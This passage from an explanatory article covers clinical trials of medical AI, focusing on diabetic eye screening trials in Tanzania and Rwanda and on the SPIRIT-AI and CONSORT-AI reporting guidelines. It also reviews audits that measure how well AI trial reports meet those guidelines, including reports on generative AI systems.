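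Ong called monitoring after approval essential because the effectiveness of AI depends so much on its setting. Ong also recommended a commentary by Youssef and colleagues, who want hospitals to replace one-off external validation with "recurring local validation", in which each site repeatedly tests the software on its own patients.

A silent trial puts no patient at risk from a wrong output, and a hospital can repeat it whenever it buys a scanner or installs an update. A few weeks of silent testing in the HERMES practices would probably have revealed the incompatible scanners. But neither silent trials nor monitoring can establish that patients benefit, and Ong did not propose them as a substitute for interventional studies. Ong was also unsure who should organise such checks.

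### Trials of follow-up care

In October 2026 the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) announced the results of a trial much closer to what Keane and Topol had asked for, again with Keane among the authors. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (LSHTM, 2026) covers 2,378 people who attended diabetic eye screening at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. Half had AI-supported screening and half had standard screening. The protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024), specified that people would be assigned to the two groups at random. The AI group received their results and counselling on the spot. The others got theirs by phone after a person had graded the images, typically two to four weeks later.

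Among people with retinopathy serious enough to refer, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. About 64% of the AI group still did not attend in that time. Those who attended did so after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's page *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

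The trial tested a package of care, so the software's accuracy may have had little to do with the gain in attendance. ICEH suggests that face-to-face counselling may explain part of it. A human grader in the room might have achieved as much, but Tanzania has too few specialists for that, and the software made immediate results practical. Treatment is known to preserve vision in diabetic retinopathy, so earlier attendance should help, but the trial did not measure the effect on sight. The Tanzanian health ministry has committed to using AI in screening programmes in several regions.

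An earlier trial of 275 people in Rwanda had a similar result. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* summarises the trial and gives attendance as 51.5% among people who got immediate AI results and 39.6% among those who waited for human grading. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* pools six studies and puts attendance after AI screening at 1.9 times the usual level (95% interval 1.2 to 3.0). The results varied widely between studies, so a health service should not expect that exact figure.

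Most research on AI for eyes still falls well short of this. *Ophthalmic AI Fails the Clinical Trial Test* (Yesil, 2026) describes a systematic review in the Journal of Clinical Medicine of 270 studies published between 2015 and 2026. Of these, 130 claimed external validation, but only 95 tested performance on clinical, geographic, prospective or real-world data. Those 95 could include studies that used old scans from another city, so probably fewer were prospective. Yesil writes that 49 studies compared software with clinicians in a "head-to-head clinical trial", though such comparisons are often only accuracy studies. Only three of the 270 involved optometrists, the intended users of Keane's 2018 system.

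In a 2026 article on the clinical value of eye-care software (*AI*), Jin and Grzybowski also find that most studies are still retrospective. They rate diabetic eye screening as the most mature use and OCT-based referral as only moderately mature, partly because scanners differ and referral decisions depend on local arrangements. Both problems had already appeared in HERMES.

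## What SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI require, and what trials report

The HERMES team reported that the AI system could not process scans from nearly half the patients. If they had left this out, another hospital might have bought the system without knowing that its scanners would not work with it. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, published together in September 2020, list the details of this kind that investigators should include in a trial's protocol and report.

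### How the group made the guidelines

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) report in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* that the Operations Team drew up 29 candidate items from the few AI trials with published results, the 2019 meta-analysis and experts' suggestions. Twenty-six suited both guidelines, and three suited only trial reports.

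In September 2019 the team invited 169 people to a Delphi survey, which uses rounds of voting to move a group towards agreement. Participants scored each item from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning critical. The first round drew 103 responses and the second 91, and participants proposed 12 more items. In January 2020, 31 of them met in Birmingham for two days, discussed all 41 items and voted on each by anonymous keypad. An item needed 80% of the vote to be included. The team then tested the draft checklists on 34 people and changed only the wording.

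The group at the meeting included patients, FDA staff and editors from the Lancet, JAMA and the BMJ. Keane appears to have belonged to it as well as to the Steering Group. The votes were anonymous, so nobody can tell which items Keane favoured.

The group voting on the items had only a handful of published AI trials to draw on and, as Cruz Rivera and colleagues note, no published protocols, so it often had to anticipate problems that nobody had yet met in practice. Most medical AI at the time detected or diagnosed disease, and Liu and colleagues thought this had probably influenced the choice of items.

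### How the two lists differ

CONSORT-AI has 14 items for trial reports. SPIRIT-AI has the same 14, reworded as plans, plus one more. For the extra item, investigators should describe the existing evidence for the AI intervention, including unpublished evidence, and consider whether it comes from a similar use, setting and population. An ethics committee needs this information to decide whether the software is ready to affect patients' care.

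For example, the protocol explains how staff will handle unusable scans, and the report states how many there were and what happened to those patients.

### What the items cover

**Intended use and setting.** Authors should state in the title or abstract that the intervention uses AI, what type of model it is and what it is for. They should also explain who uses it and at what point in a patient's care, which patients were eligible, and what equipment or local adjustment each site needed. The same X-ray software could replace a radiologist, give a second opinion or settle disagreements between two radiologists. Without these details, a reader cannot tell which use the trial tested or whether another clinic could run the software.

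Authors should name the software version, say whether earlier studies used the same one, and report any change during the trial. If two trials of a product disagree and neither names the version, a reader can't tell whether they tested the same software, or whether the accuracy studies that justified the trials still apply.

**Selection and quality of input data.** Authors should state any minimum standard for the data, how staff obtained and selected it, and how much was poor or missing. They should separate patients excluded before randomisation because of their scans from those dropped from the analysis afterwards. Without this information, readers cannot judge how many ordinary patients the system would work for, or whether leaving out hard cases improved the result. In the IDx-DR trial, counting people with ungradable images as errors lowered sensitivity below the target.

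**Human handling and use of the output.** Some systems depend on a person to prepare the data, such as an endoscopist who picks the video clips. Authors should describe that work and the skill it takes, specify the system's output and explain how the output affected care. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the software or its operator caused a mistake, or whether less experienced staff would get the same results.

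Authors should report any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors, or explain why they did none. Two systems might each miss 5% of cancers, one at random and the other mostly in one ethnic group. A reader who knows only the overall rate cannot tell which patients the software is unsafe for. Liu and colleagues encourage authors to compare error rates between patient groups, but the checklist does not require it.

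Authors should state whether and how others can obtain the AI system or its code, and under what restrictions. They may report that neither is available. If they say nothing, other researchers cannot judge whether an independent test is possible.

### Flags that clinicians ignore

The information reported under item 5(vi), on how the AI's output contributed to decisions, can change how a trial's result is interpreted. Suppose a hospital tests software that flags patients who need urgent treatment. Of 100 such patients in the AI group, the software flags 90, but clinicians act on only 60 of the flags, so 40 patients are treated late. In the comparison group, clinicians without the software also treat 60 of 100 promptly. If 10% of patients die after prompt treatment and 20% after late treatment, each group has 14 deaths, and the trial finds no benefit.

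A much worse system that flagged only 60 of the 100 would also lead to 14 deaths if clinicians followed every flag. That system would need better software. In the original trial, the hospital needs to find out why clinicians did not act on 30 correct flags. Perhaps there were no free beds, or so many false alarms that staff had stopped trusting the system. If clinicians had acted on all 90 correct flags, there might have been 11 deaths instead of 14, although some of the 30 patients may have been too frail for the treatment.

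A reader who sees only the two death rates cannot tell these cases apart, or tell either from a trial in which the treatment itself did not work. The result would still fairly reflect how well the software worked as that hospital used it. But another hospital could not tell whether to reject the software, improve it or change how staff respond to it.

Under item 5(vi), authors should explain how users interpreted and acted on the output, describe decisions in the comparison group, and report any departure from the protocol. If the protocol required clinicians to act on every flag, the 30 ignored flags would be a departure. But if it let clinicians decide, the authors could describe that arrangement accurately without mentioning that clinicians acted on only 60 flags.

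### Two contested choices

The item on poor-quality or unavailable data nearly failed. Its original wording won 77% of the vote for CONSORT-AI, about one vote short of passing, and 73% for SPIRIT-AI. After a long discussion, the group reworded it, agreed unanimously to vote again and passed it with 97% for both. Later reviewers struggled to apply the reworded item.

The group also debated systems that keep learning from new data while in use, and left them out. Liu and colleagues wrote that there were no tangible examples in healthcare and promised to return to the subject. This was reasonable in 2020, but the version item works best for software that stays the same, and many of the chatbots in recent trials change over time.

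### What the audits found

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues' *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) checked 65 trials published in the two years after CONSORT-AI came out. Keane was a co-author, as were Liu, Denniston and several others who had made the guideline. The paper's *Author Correction* (2024) later added two omitted authors, bringing the total to 22, and left the results unchanged.

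The median trial satisfied 90% of the 51-item checklist, which includes 37 items from the 2010 version of CONSORT that apply to any randomised trial. On the 14 AI items alone, the median was 86%. Only 10 of the 65 reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI. Their median on the full checklist was 96%, compared with 84% for reports that named no guideline, though careful authors may be more likely to use a checklist. Only three of the 52 journals required or recommended CONSORT-AI, although its developers had written to the editors of more than 110 journals.

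Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, found lower scores in a smaller sample. The 19 trial reports satisfied 65% of the AI items, and 21 protocols satisfied 68% of the SPIRIT-AI items. Only two protocols explained how investigators would handle poor-quality data, and only five described plans for analysing errors. SPIRIT-AI is supposed to make teams plan for such problems, but most of these teams either made no plan or did not write it down. But about a third of the protocols date from 2021 or earlier, so some teams had little or no chance to use the guideline.

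In October 2026, Ko, Hwang and colleagues published *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, an audit of 74 reports from 73 trials. All but one of the reports described tests of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Only nine reports cited CONSORT-AI.

The table shows the percentage of reports that satisfied each AI item in the three audits.

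| What authors should state (CONSORT-AI item) | 65 trials, 2020–22 | 19 primary care trials | 74 generative AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI and type of model, in title or abstract (1a,b(i)) | 89 | 84 | 86.5 |
| Intended use, in title or abstract (1a,b(ii)) | 100 | 100 | 98.6 |
| Place in care and intended users (2a(i)) | 98 | 100 | 79.7 |
| Which patients were eligible (4a(i)) | 98 | 95 | 89.2 |
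| How sites integrated the system (4b) | 98 | 100 | 28.4 |
| Software version (5(i)) | 20 | 63 | 23.0 |
| Which input data were eligible (4a(ii)) | 74 | 26 | 4.1 |
| How staff obtained and selected input data (5(ii)) | 97 | 68 | 12.2 |
| Handling of poor or missing input data (5(iii)) | 63 | 11 | 0 |
| Human handling of input data (5(iv)) | 97 | 79 | 33.8 |
| The system's output (5(v)) | 100 | 79 | 94.6 |
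| How the output affected decisions (5(vi)) | 100 | 74 | 51.5 |
| Performance errors (19) | 77 | 11 | 36.5 |
| Access to the system or code (25) | 42 | 16 | 41.9 |

### Why the scores are not comparable

Much of the apparent sharp drop in reporting between the 2024 and 2026 audits in the table may come from the scoring. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as satisfied if it did not apply to a trial. Ko and colleagues excluded such trials when calculating adherence. If four of ten trials report an item, two fail to, and the item does not apply to the other four, the 2024 method gives 80% and the 2026 method gives 67%.

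That rule explains little of the gap, because Ko and colleagues rarely judged an item inapplicable. Their strict scoring probably matters more. They turned the guideline's explanatory text into a list of questions and gave credit for an item only if the report answered every question that applied. The output item has one question and the item on poor-quality data has eight. A report would fail the version item if it named the software version but did not say whether the version had changed during the trial. Martindale and colleagues also required every part of an item, but they describe no such list, and they relaxed the requirement to name the type of model.

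When Ko and colleagues gave partial credit instead, scores rose from 12% to 46% for obtaining and selecting data, and from 34% to 69% for human handling. The score for poor-quality data rose only to 5%, so strict marking does not explain its low score.

The audits also covered different products. Software that assists with endoscopy was the most common intervention in the 2024 audit, and conversational systems dominated the 2026 one. Their overall figures also measure different things. The 90% is a median across trials on a mostly general checklist, while the published counts in the 2026 audit imply that the reports satisfied about 49% of the applicable AI items.

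### Neglect and poor fit

Authors may omit an item because they did not know or care that the guideline includes it, or because it makes little sense for their software. Ko and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI did significantly better on the items about human handling of data and access to the system, which suggests that other authors had neglected them. The evidence is weak because only nine reports cited the guideline.

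Much of the poor reporting of performance errors also looks like neglect, since authors who did no error analysis could have satisfied the item by explaining why. Martindale and colleagues did find it hard to say what would count as an error in, for example, AI-delivered counselling, where a bad reply may be subtle. Neglect also seems to explain the gaps in reporting how the output was used. All 23 reports on systems for clinicians explained how the output contributed to decisions, compared with 6 of 38 on systems for patients and the public. People without medical training probably need more help interpreting a chatbot's answer, so instructions to users matter most in reports on systems for them.

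The item on poor-quality data fits generative AI badly. Investigators can set a minimum resolution for a scan, but there is no obvious threshold for a patient's vague question. None of the 72 reports to which the item applied covered it fully. Ko and colleagues propose that authors define what users must not enter, such as identifying details, and explain how they prevented it. Part of the existing item still makes sense for chatbots, because investigators could report how many conversations broke off or contained too little information to answer. The item was also unclear for older software, and Martindale and colleagues' reviewers disagreed over how it differed from the item on which input data were eligible.

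Authors can comply with the version item without identifying what they tested. The name "GPT-4" covered several versions that performed differently, and companies often update chatbots without a public record of the changes. The same model may also behave differently on a public website than through a direct software connection, because the company can add hidden instructions or a search tool to the website.

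Ko and colleagues found that the checklist omits two important details, the system prompt and the inference settings. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything. Only 20 of the 74 reports gave it. The inference settings include the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. In an experiment they cite, researchers gave GPT-4o four emergency cases 250 times each at five temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the accuracy of its leading diagnosis fell from 100% to 89.4%, and the average number of different diagnoses rose from 4.5 to 26.25.

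In principle, the general CONSORT checklist already covers both details, because authors should describe an intervention fully enough for others to replicate it. But an editor can check a named item much more easily than a general requirement. Other checklists for language models, such as TRIPOD-LLM, include many of the missing details but are not designed for randomised trials. In *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, Huo, Collins and colleagues advise trial authors to use CONSORT alongside these checklists, so someone reporting a chatbot trial may need three checklists.

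### The 2025 revisions

The AI extensions add items to versions of CONSORT and SPIRIT that are now out of date. CONSORT 2025 has 30 items, seven of them new, and Hopewell and colleagues say authors should no longer use the 2010 version. SPIRIT 2025 has 34 items, after Chan and colleagues added two, revised five, and deleted or merged five.

The AI items still apply, but their numbers no longer match those in the new CONSORT list. CONSORT-AI places the software version and the use of the output under the old item 5, on interventions, which is now item 13. Performance errors come under harms, which has moved from item 19 to item 27. Hopewell and colleagues plan to work with the leaders of CONSORT extensions to align them with the new list. Until then, they recommend using the existing extensions, so researchers reporting AI trials have to match the two lists themselves.

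Under item 24a, one of the new items, authors describe how staff actually delivered the intervention, including whether they did so as planned. This gives authors a more direct reason than anything in CONSORT-AI to report that clinicians acted on only 60 of 90 flags.

Nobody appears to have announced an update to either AI extension. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines, listed none in its register *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* in April 2026, although it has a separate list for AI. In 2024, Martindale and colleagues suggested minor changes to CONSORT-AI and named medical language models as a possible focus for the next version. In October 2026, Ko and colleagues were still calling for an extension for generative AI.
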